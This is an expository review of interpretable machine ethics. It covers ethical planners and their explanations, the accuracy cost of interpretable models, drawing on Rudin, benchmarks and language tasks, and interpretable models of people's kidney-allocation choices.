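Krarup and colleagues state propositions that guarantee certain properties of their planner. When the program adds a principle to a planning problem, any plan that solves the new problem also solves the original one and satisfies the principle. If the new problem has no solution, the original has no permissible plan. So if the underlying search is reliable and the conductor hears that no permissible plan includes pulling the lever, then no such plan exists in the model.

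These propositions are about plans, not explanations. The reasons are faithful because the program obtains them from the same formula that produced the verdict.

The formula is only as good as the values the designer assigns. Lindner and Möllney point out that many textbooks take deontology to forbid pulling the lever, while their program permits it because they gave pulling a value of 0. A designer who equated pulling the lever with killing could give it a negative value, and the same principle would then forbid it. Both explanations would be faithful, but each would end with a number that the program contains no justification for. In the kidney example, B reached the same limit by asking why the cutoff was six years.

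The designer also has to decide what counts as causing something. Krarup and colleagues say a plan causes a fact if one of its actions has that fact as an effect and the fact still holds at the end. Lindner and Möllney also require that the fact would have been false without the action. If a robot's action kills someone who would have died anyway, it caused the death under the first definition but not the second, so do-no-harm would forbid the action in the first program and permit it in the second.

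The proofs do not cover perception either. If a camera misses the person on the side track, the model will contain no death there, do-no-harm will permit pulling, and the program will report that pulling causes no death. This explanation is faithful to the computation but wrong about the world. It could still be useful, since a conductor who can see the person would immediately know what had gone wrong.

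An explanation can give the wrong kind of reason even when the model is correct. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker about visiting a friend in hospital. The friend would hope to hear something about care, so a visitor who explained that visiting is not bad, or that it causes no harm, would miss the point.

Instead of writing every rule by hand, designers can have a system learn rules from cases that people have already judged. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) favour inductive logic programming, which needs few examples and produces if-then rules that people can read and correct. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas, used this technique to learn when one action should take precedence over another, but it still relies on a numerical weight for each duty.

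### The cost of computing, obeying and explaining

Some principles take much less computation to apply than others. For deontology, Krarup and colleagues' planner deletes the bad actions before searching. For do-no-harm, it adds a marker to each bad fact to record whether an action produced it. Utilitarianism is harder because the planner has to establish that no better outcome was reachable. It lists every possible outcome, each a set of facts, and tries them in order from highest value to lowest until it can reach one. If that outcome does not achieve the robot's goal, the planner reports that no plan is permissible.

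With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ sets. The trolley case has three facts and so 8 sets. The search first tries the two outcomes in which nobody dies, which it cannot reach, and succeeds on the third attempt with the outcome of pulling. Ten facts would give 1,024 sets, and thirty would give more than a billion. The search may well stop early, but the algorithm first lists every set, and a hospital ward has many more than thirty morally relevant facts.

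Finding the reasons takes extra time. Lindner and Möllney's program explained a simple trolley case very quickly under do-no-harm, but took several minutes on a desktop computer under the principle of double effect, which treats harm differently depending on whether the agent intended it. The program listed every minimal reason, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

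Besides taking computing time, a moral rule may make a system worse at its task, and this loss is easily mistaken for an effect of making the system explainable. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) offers a way to distinguish the two. Its planner looks for the best policy (a full set of instructions for what to do in each situation) that obeys a separately stated moral rule. The paper defines the "price of morality" as the largest difference, across all situations, between the value of this policy and the value of the best policy found without the rule.

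They measured it for a simulated self-driving car on three journeys through a small city. The car's reward depends on travel time, so the losses come from driving more slowly or taking a longer route.

| Moral rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive above the speed limit | 14.6% | 20.1% |
| As above, and slow down when there are many pedestrians | 21.1% | 27.9% |
| Drive smoothly and carefully, with the most generous allowance for lapses | 7.2% | 18.9% |
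| Imitate drivers who are cautious and avoid highways and crowded places | 30.3% | 94.4% |

These losses come from obeying the ethical rule, not from being explainable. A car controlled by an opaque network would lose at least as much time if it obeyed the same rule. Measuring the time lost to explainability would require comparing the best readable system with the best opaque one under the same rule, which Svegliato and colleagues did not do. In their simulated city the difference would be zero, because the planner finds an exactly optimal policy under the rule. On real roads an opaque system might do better, since a model simple enough for this kind of planning leaves a great deal out. Svegliato and colleagues mention a car whose ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife.

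Stating the rule separately may also improve decisions. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven experts in planning and robotics to use two methods to make the car meet a set of moral requirements. When the experts wrote a separate rule, they took 24 minutes on average, and every policy met the requirements. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of the policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible because a small change to a reward can have large and unexpected effects on behaviour.

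### Adding learned perception

All of these systems need someone to supply the facts in a structured form. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 instead use a neural network to interpret the situation, but still use explicit rules to decide what is allowed. In *NAEL* (2025), a typical example, a neural layer observes the world and a symbolic layer excludes actions that are too likely to violate an ethical principle.

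*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a simple ethical governor for a simulated robot arm. A small language model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. A formula then calculates a risk score, with weights of 0.6 for that probability, 0.2 for the model's uncertainty and 0.2 for the variance of its probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task.

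Anyone can follow this rule, but errors can arise before it applies. The language model was right on about 73% of examples held back from training, and it classed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions (about a third) as acceptable. "The arm stopped because the score was above the threshold" would be a faithful explanation, but the operator would also want to know why the score was high, which depends on the network's internal workings. Outsiders can at least find faults in the readable part. For example, when there are only two possible labels, the variance is greatest when the model is certain, so certainty that a task is safe raises its risk score, which is presumably not what a safety rule should do.

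*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to draft ethical rules. A person supplies the planning problem and broad principles, such as privacy, and the model proposes specific rules that fit them. The person reviews and ranks these rules before a planner applies them. An explanation can then cite a rule that a person approved, which helps if someone later asks for a justification.

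*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed of the recent designs. GRACE surrounds a learned agent with two components. A moral module uses ranked reasons to determine which types of action are permissible, and a guard blocks anything else. The main example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classes the patient's location as private, so the assistant cannot alert anyone and does nothing. A human adviser then objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds this as a new reason that outranks privacy. Everyone involved can see which rule caused the failure and what the correction was.

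The patient's next message makes the same threat and asks the assistant not to intervene. The patient's wish now conflicts with the risk of harm, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The module therefore permits the assistant to either report the risk or respect the wish. The module's reasons explain why both options were permitted, but the opaque learned agent makes the choice, on which the patient's life may depend. An adviser could rank these two reasons afterwards, but a system with many reasons will have many pairs that nobody has thought to rank. The module also depends on correctly inferring from a message that harm is foreseeable, which is difficult even for a human therapist.

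Jahn and colleagues report early implementations of the idea for language models and for agents that learn by trial and error, and are building a full version. They have not yet measured how much the moral module reduces an agent's performance or how good its justifications are.

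## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

Designers of rule-based systems have rarely measured how much accuracy they give up for readability. There is much more evidence about models that learn from past cases to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay, because statisticians and computer scientists have long compared readable and opaque models on the same data.

### The trade-off as an optimisation problem

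A learning program searches a set of possible models for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat the demand for interpretability as a restriction on this search. Call the full set of models H, and the models in it that someone has judged interpretable I. Let R̂(h) be the share of past cases that model h gets wrong. Since every model in I is also in H,

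min R̂(h) over H ≤ min R̂(h) over I.

So the restriction can never improve the fit to past cases. But designers care about new cases, and the model that fits the past best may have picked up accidents of the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide the error on new cases into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the set could achieve. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because the designer has to choose a model from a limited sample and may miss the best one. Restricting the search can only raise the first or leave it unchanged, but it may reduce the second, since a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents. Some invented numbers show how the balance can tip:

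| | All models | Interpretable models only |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 20% | 22% |
| Estimation error with few past cases | 6% | 2% |
| Total with few past cases | 26% | 24% |
| Estimation error with many past cases | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Total with many past cases | 20.5% | 22.2% |

How many cases count as "many" depends on how flexible the full set is. One measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest group of cases that the set can fit perfectly no matter how they are labeled. When there are far more past cases than the VC dimension, estimation error is small for both sets, and any remaining gap comes from approximation error.

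The restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Take rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and not d) or (e and f)". Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form, even when one fits the data perfectly. The proofs assume that two classes of computational problem are different, as most experts think. An efficient algorithm does exist if the rule may be written as a longer list of three-part conditions that must all hold. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the list could draw on 64,000 such conditions, and few people could read it.

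Many methods put a price on complexity instead of setting a limit. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the general form, which is to choose the model f that minimises

(share of past cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f).

If size is the number of rules and λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list that gets 30% of cases wrong scores 0.33, and a four-rule list that gets 29.5% wrong scores 0.335, so the program keeps the shorter list.

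### Why an accurate simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally needs complex models, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. In the same article he observed that many different models often have about the same error, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the dilemma disappears where the Rashomon effect holds.

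The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 28% wrong. A large and varied set probably includes something simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, makes this more precise:

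1. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model close to it, at a distance of at most δ. Distance here means how much the two models' outputs differ.
2. Suppose the Rashomon set has room for k separate balls of radius δ, where a ball is a central model together with everything within δ of it.
3. Each ball then contains a simple model, and these are all different because the balls do not overlap.
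4. So at least k simple models are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

The argument's first step is the most likely to fail. It is reasonable for smooth relationships, where a simpler curve can approximate a more complicated one, but less so if the right answer depends on complicated combinations of inputs. "Simple" in this argument also means only that a model belongs to a smaller mathematical class, so a patient or a judge might still be unable to follow it.

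Rudin thinks that Rashomon sets are large mainly because outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model that uses only the records can predict both correctly. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts tend to choose simpler classes of model, and within those classes a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), if several very different algorithms score similarly on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. This test is easy to run, but it gives only an indication, and the analyst still has to find the simple model.

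### Rudin's evidence

In a 2018 article, Rudin called the idea that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or income. She wrote that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

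Rudin's best-known example comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers gave entrants data on about 10,000 loan applicants and asked them to build an opaque model of who would default, then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that combines an applicant's details into ten subscales, and those into a final score. Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that it was right 73.8% of the time, against 73% for the best opaque model, a large collection of decision trees. An even simpler model from IBM, which used six questions, reached 71.8%.

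A lead of 0.8 points is small enough to treat as a tie, and Rudin's 2018 article describes the result as no difference in performance. A tie still refutes the assumption behind the competition. IBM's result suggests that going down to six questions lowered accuracy by about two points, so simplifying a model may reduce accuracy only slightly at first and then by more.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice what is wrong with the data. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when engineers read the models and pointed out errors and false assumptions. Researchers usually measure the trade-off by comparing models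 on a fixed dataset, which leaves out this benefit.

Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data wrongly. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs 137 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 75% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Not every mistake changes the score, but those that do may make a model less accurate in use than in testing.

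COMPAS is also the subject of a comparison that Rudin and others often cite. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules, which predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows no gain in accuracy from secrecy, but it is weak evidence on whether complexity would improve accuracy. The credit result is better evidence.

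### Objections

Babic and Cohen accept that Rudin has found many areas where opaque models have no apparent advantage, but they doubt that this holds for problems with very many inputs. A law school could publish an admissions rule based on two scores, and applicants could work out their own chances. If the rule used 10,000 facts about each applicant, it would no longer be a useful guide, even if it were just a long sum. Image recognition and forecasts from genetic data often use millions of inputs, many of which mean nothing by themselves.

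They also cite Dziugaite and colleagues for a mathematical argument that a trade-off exists, because the best model in a restricted set may be worse than the best model overall. The argument is correct, but it covers only approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues themselves conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible when estimation error is also considered.

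*Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) shows within a formal framework that, for any given simple classifier, some more complex one is both fairer and more accurate. But the improvement could be tiny, and a designer with limited data might not find the better model. The result is still a reason to check how a simple model affects fairness as well as accuracy.

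Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as simple. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because he had in mind linear formulas, in which each extra year of age must change the score by the same amount, and decision trees that the computers of 1984 could not optimise. Her own notion includes anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models. An additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

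score = f₁(life-years gained) + f₂(years waited) + f₃(number of dependents).

The curve for years waited could rise steeply at first and then flatten, which a linear formula cannot express. A person can inspect each curve, so the model is decomposable. But it is harder to simulate than the three-point kidney rule, and ten subscales are harder still. Rudin's results therefore support the claim that decomposable models can match opaque ones on tabular data, but give less support to the claim that a rule that B could apply unaided would also match them.

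The two sides want similar policies. Rudin has proposed forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or at least making companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Babic and Cohen reject a general ban because it could hold back innovation, but they want the interpretable model to be the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one is more suitable. Both policies require someone to try the simple model first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) also recommends this, then adding complexity gradually and measuring what each step gains.

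### Benchmarks on tables

Researchers who favour interpretable models are more likely to publish the cases where those models outperform others, so individual successes could reflect selection. Benchmarks that run many methods on many datasets reduce this problem.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is the most direct evidence on the question because it compares interpretable models with standard alternatives under the same conditions. The finding rules out the idea that only opaque models can be highly accurate, but an opaque model could still be the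 most accurate on a particular dataset.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a much larger study, comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with each other, so their results cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. The results do show that accuracy can vary greatly between interpretable methods. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, did best, and plain linear formulas were near the bottom. A designer who tried only a linear formula could easily overestimate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

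In choosing between two categories, the same additive model had a slight lead, and most of the others performed similarly. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would perform best from features of the dataset, such as its size and how much the categories overlapped. This worked fairly well when the task was to predict a quantity, but hardly at all when it was to choose a category. Many ethical decisions are choices between categories, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant, so designers will usually have to try several interpretable methods before concluding that none is good enough.

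One result from Billa and colleagues fits the theory of approximation error well. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did very well on small datasets but less well on larger ones, and extra training time did not help. The formulas stayed short however much data there was, and Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's penalty on complexity stopped it from capturing finer patterns.

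The clearest drawback they found was longer computing time. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as one that builds an ordinary tree step by step. Its trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate. The extra time seems a minor drawback for a hospital or court that trains a model occasionally and uses it for years. Rudin adds that interpretable models also take up the time of analysts, who need to know the field well enough to decide what would make a model interpretable there, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build such models. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, the computing and analysts' time cost less than a flawed or overly complicated model.

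Opaque models for tables have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on many datasets. Given a new table of past cases and one undecided case, they predict the outcome without further training. KernelICL, the system presented in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), makes the last step of this process visible. It gives each past case a weight and predicts the weighted average of the outcomes. In one version, it picks a fixed number of the most similar cases and weights them equally. If it picks five past borrowers and four of them repaid, it predicts an 80% chance of repayment, and a loan officer can look at all five files.

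Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL performs on par with existing tabular foundation models on 55 benchmark datasets. But readers can follow only how it averages past cases, not how the network determines which cases count as similar. A rejected loan applicant could learn which five borrowers determined the result without learning why the network treated them as similar, which is probably what the applicant would want to contest. KernelICL is therefore evidence that a model can be made partly interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by making the similarity judgement readable too.

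### Language and images

Rudin's argument from noise implies that simple models should do worse where there is little noise. An image of a chair always contains a chair, so a good enough model could be right nearly every time, and noise explains fewer of a simple model's errors. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

Rudin thinks designers can still build some interpretability into image models. One network learns typical parts of each category from its training images, such as the head of a particular species of bird. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble these examples. The comparisons are part of the computation rather than a post hoc explanation, and Rudin reports that the network is nearly as accurate as the networks her colleagues built it from. As with KernelICL, the network itself learns what counts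 as a resemblance.

Language has a more precise measurement. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Their system works in four steps:

1. One language model breaks both sentences into short statements.
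2. Another turns each statement into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, using a fixed list of 28 relations. "The girls are playing" becomes "girl, capable of, play".
3. The program adds facts from a database of general knowledge, for instance that a girl is a child and that parks are outdoors.
4. A small language model reads only the triples and gives the answer.

An auditor can therefore see every input to the final model. To measure how much accuracy this gave up, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same small model on the original sentences and compared the results. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

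| Test | Sentences | Triples | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 |

The loss on captions is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it may be close to zero. The losses on the adversarial items are much too large to be explained by that variation. People wrote those items to fool strong language models, and the answers often depend on details that the triples leave out. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple, and triples can't express "at least three", "may" or "believes that" well. Another 600,000 training examples barely narrowed the gap, which suggests that the format itself limits accuracy, a problem Dziugaite and colleagues would call approximation error.

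Moral judgements about a text often depend on such details, for example whether someone will hurt another person or only may, or whether they believed that a gun was loaded. The loss of accuracy on moral questions could therefore be closer to the adversarial figures than to the caption figure, though this experiment did not test moral questions.

The system is also only partly interpretable, even with the measured loss of accuracy. The model that reads the triples is a neural network with 800 million parameters, so an auditor knows what information it had but not how it used that information. Replacing it with a model that a person could follow would presumably reduce accuracy further. Boufouss and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the triples easy to check.

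### What the accuracy figure measures

These comparisons all count a model as accurate when it matches a recorded answer, but in ethical decisions that answer is often a substitute for what people care about. The CORELS list, for example, predicts arrests rather than crimes. Babic and Cohen make a similar point with their imaginary law school, which wants to admit the most "admissible" students. Admissibility may not exist as a general quality, or may not be measurable, so the school predicts grades instead. A model that predicts grades better may not choose a better class, because a good class also depends on the mix of students.

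Accuracy is harder to measure when the target is a moral judgement, because hospitals have no record of who ought to have received a kidney. A hospital could use people's opinions as the target instead, but if 60 out of 100 people would choose patient A and 40 would choose patient B, no model can match more than 60% of the answers to that question, and the most accurate model always gives the majority's answer.

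A learning program treats this kind of disagreement as noise, so by Rudin's reasoning a simple model should do about as well as a complex one. But the 40 people may have thought carefully and concluded that B's two children matter more than A's longer wait. A simple model that ignored dependents might lose little measured accuracy while leaving out the consideration they found decisive. So when models predict ethical judgments, a small accuracy gap is weaker evidence that nothing important is missing than when they predict loan repayments.

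Rashomon sets also mean that accuracy often cannot determine which decision to make in an individual case. Two models that each get 27% of yes-or-no cases wrong could disagree on as many as 54% of them if they never made the same mistake. One might put A first and the other B. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, presents this variety as an opportunity, since a large set may include models that satisfy a fairness constraint or rely on features that people trust. Choosing among the models is then partly an ethical decision, and whoever chooses one that puts A first owes B a justification on grounds other than accuracy.

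Babic and Cohen would accept losing some accuracy, or "perhaps even a lot", to make organ allocation transparent. That loss is easier to defend in the part of the system that weighs patients' competing claims, where people disagree about what the system should aim for, than in the part that predicts survival. Less accurate survival predictions could lead to a kidney going to someone who gains little from it, and people who disagree about how to weigh waiting time and dependents could still agree that this was a mistake.

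## Interpretable models of people's moral judgements

To model people's opinions about who should get a kidney, researchers usually show them pairs of imaginary patients, ask which patient should get the only available kidney, and train a model on the answers. The model can then choose between patients whom nobody has compared. Some researchers want to use such models to break ties in kidney exchanges, and others want to build decision aids that reflect the values of the person using them.

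A model can predict people's choices well without using the same rule they do. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having one or more dependents. A model that gives half a point per dependent will match this person's scores for patients with no dependents and patients with two. But it gives a second dependent as much weight as the first, while the person gives the second no weight. If few choices depend on whether a patient has a second dependent, the model will still predict almost all of the person's choices.

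Process fidelity is the degree to which a model reproduces how people decide as well as what they decide. It differs from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation is true of the system. The half-point model is easy to explain faithfully, but it misdescribes the person. Neural networks often predict human behaviour well but typically give no interpretable account of the process behind it, as *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) observes.

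### How people say they choose

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024. Each imagined joining a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys, said which facts about patients should matter, and then thought aloud about three pairs of patients. The second and third pairs were difficult and were the same for everyone. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

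They described several kinds of rule:

- Thresholds. Some counted dependents as a yes-or-no matter. Others had heard from the interviewer that patients live 5 to 10 years on dialysis on average, and only gave weight to waiting times in that range.
- Ignoring small differences. One interviewee set aside a two-year difference in waiting time because the patients differed by more in life expectancy.
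- A single deciding feature, often after discarding the others.
- Points. One interviewee counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other.
- Features that depend on each other. For two interviewees, children mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for this to be likely.

Most interviewees thought that giving each feature a weight best described what they did, but they could not say what the weights were. Four of the 20 changed their minds about what mattered as they talked. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

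Seventeen interviewees wanted AI used cautiously in this area, although 13 thought it could be useful. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Others hoped a machine would think differently from them. Some suspected, for example, that being parents biased them towards patients with children. The interviews therefore show only that some people care about process fidelity. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated reasons may leave out things that influenced them.

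### A model built from decision rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that can represent many of these rules and learn them from a person's choices. Like other additive models, it scores each feature with its own learned rule and adds up the scores. The difference between the two patients' totals then determines the probability of choosing one over the other:

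probability of choosing A over B = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i for patients A and B, such as the years each has waited. The function hᵢ is the learned rule for that feature, which you can plot as a curve. The symbol Σᵢ means the sum over all features. The S-shaped function σ turns the difference into a probability, with a difference of zero giving 50%. A common choice is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

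Suppose the learned rules give 0.1 points per life-year gained, 1 point for having any dependents and 1 point for waiting more than six years. Patient A, from the earlier kidney example, scores 1.2 + 0 + 1 = 2.2, and B scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The 0.2 difference gives A a 55% chance of being chosen under the model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so it cannot represent the thresholds for dependents and waiting time.

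Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms about how a person's choices should behave:

1. Swapping the order in which the two patients appear does not change either patient's chances.
2. The probabilities for A against B and for B against C are enough to work out the probability for A against C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some possible rival would produce exactly that probability.
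4. The effects of changing two features separately are enough to work out the effect of changing both.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single overall score and that choices depend only on the difference between scores. With the σ above, someone who chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, must choose A over C 88% of the time. The third axiom is a technical condition that no finite set of patients can meet exactly. The fourth splits the overall score into one curve per feature. A weaker version lets the curves depend on another feature, which covers the interviewee who cared about children only if the patient was young.

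### How accurate it is

The choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which includes two studies of people recruited online. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years waiting, expected working hours and obesity.

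Cousins and colleagues used data from 15 participants in Study One, who made about 383 choices each on average, and 40 in Study Two, who made about 330. They also created five simulated deciders, each following a known rule based on what the interviewees had described. For each person or simulated decider, they trained a separate model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with 20 random splits. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

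| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Small neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Ordinary additive model | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |

The new model's lead over logistic regression in Study Two is 0.01, or about one choice in a test set of 100, and the standard deviation is five times as large. Even its lead of 0.04 over the neural network is smaller than one standard deviation. The scores probably vary this much because some people are easier to predict than others, so the variation does not rule out a small but consistent advantage. However, Cousins and colleagues describe the new model and logistic regression as comparable for every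 real participant. The results are good evidence that a readable model need not be less accurate on this task, which fits the wider benchmarks on tabular data, but they give almost no reason to prefer the new model to logistic regression for predicting real people's choices.

For the simulated deciders, the new model led logistic regression by a larger margin, 0.04, and beat both logistic regression and the neural network on four of the five. This is less impressive because Cousins and colleagues chose rules for these deciders of the kind they had designed the model to learn. An ordinary additive model came within 0.01 of the new model.

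### What the model shows about one participant

The stronger argument for the new model is that it describes people's choices in more detail. Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with P4, a participant in Study One. According to the fitted model, P4 cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about past crimes. A first dependent mattered much more to P4 than a second. The decades of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

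Logistic regression showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and that crimes mattered little, but it did not show the other two patterns. A decision tree showed both of those patterns and the two most important features, but not that crimes mattered little. These differences could affect a decision aid. If two patients each had a child and one would gain an extra decade of life, logistic regression would count the extra decade in that patient's favour, whereas P4 would not if the new model is right.

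But it may not be right. It got more than a fifth of P4's choices wrong, and its accuracy of 0.78 was close to logistic regression's 0.76, with each figure well within the other's spread. The tree's accuracy was 0.70. As with Rashomon sets, models that predict about equally well can explain the same choices differently, and some of the detail in P4's curves could be due to chance in the sample. A direct test would be to show P4 many new pairs on which the models disagree, such as two patients who both have children but would gain different amounts of life.

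### Checking the process against the truth

Researchers write the rules that simulated deciders follow, so they can check a model's process against those rules. One simulated decider, DM1, uses the three-point kidney rule with random noise added to the difference in points. With this noise, a patient who is one point ahead loses about 16% of the time, and a tie is a coin toss. No model could come close to 100% accuracy on DM1's choices, so the new model's 0.76 may be near the limit. Logistic regression scored 0.74.

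The new model recovered two of DM1's three rules well. Its curve for dependents jumps between zero dependents and one, and its curve for waiting time jumps after six years. The third rule gives a point to whichever patient would gain more life-years, and no sum of separate curves can express this exactly. If the curve for life-years rises by one point between 5 and 10 years and by another between 10 and 15, it must rise by two points between 5 and 15, but DM1 awards only one point for that difference.

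The same limitation affects DM5, the one simulated decider on which the new model had no advantage. DM5 counts how many features favour each patient and chooses the patient with more. This rule can go round in a circle:

| | Life-years gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Patient Q | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient R | 15 | 0 | 3 |

If the patients are otherwise alike, Q beats P on two of three features, R beats Q on two, and P beats R on two. A model that gives each patient a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. Yet counting advantages is one of the shortcuts that Keswani and colleagues heard about, and Cousins and colleagues cite it as a reason for modelling people's rules. Their model has high process fidelity for people who use thresholds, but lower fidelity for people who count advantages.

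For real people, there is no known rule to check a fitted model against, so the best available substitute is to compare the model with what people say about their own choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that did this for choices between options with several attributes, like homes to rent. People varied a great deal, but they were often highly accurate about how they had chosen, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This counts somewhat against the view that stated reasons are mostly rationalisations, though moral choices could be different. Agreement between a person's report and a fitted model is also weaker evidence than a match with a known rule, since the report and the model could both be wrong. Cousins and colleagues say that studies with users are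 still needed to test whether people understand and trust the learned models.

### People who change their answers

Process fidelity also assumes that a person has a stable process to reproduce. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by repeating six pairs throughout the ten sessions. In Study Two, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. Only 5 of 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

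People do not seem to have changed their answers mainly out of carelessness, because on the hard pairs they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers more when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. They may have been torn or indifferent. Someone who is indifferent can pick a different patient each day without changing their rule. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that who gets the kidney still matters to the patients.

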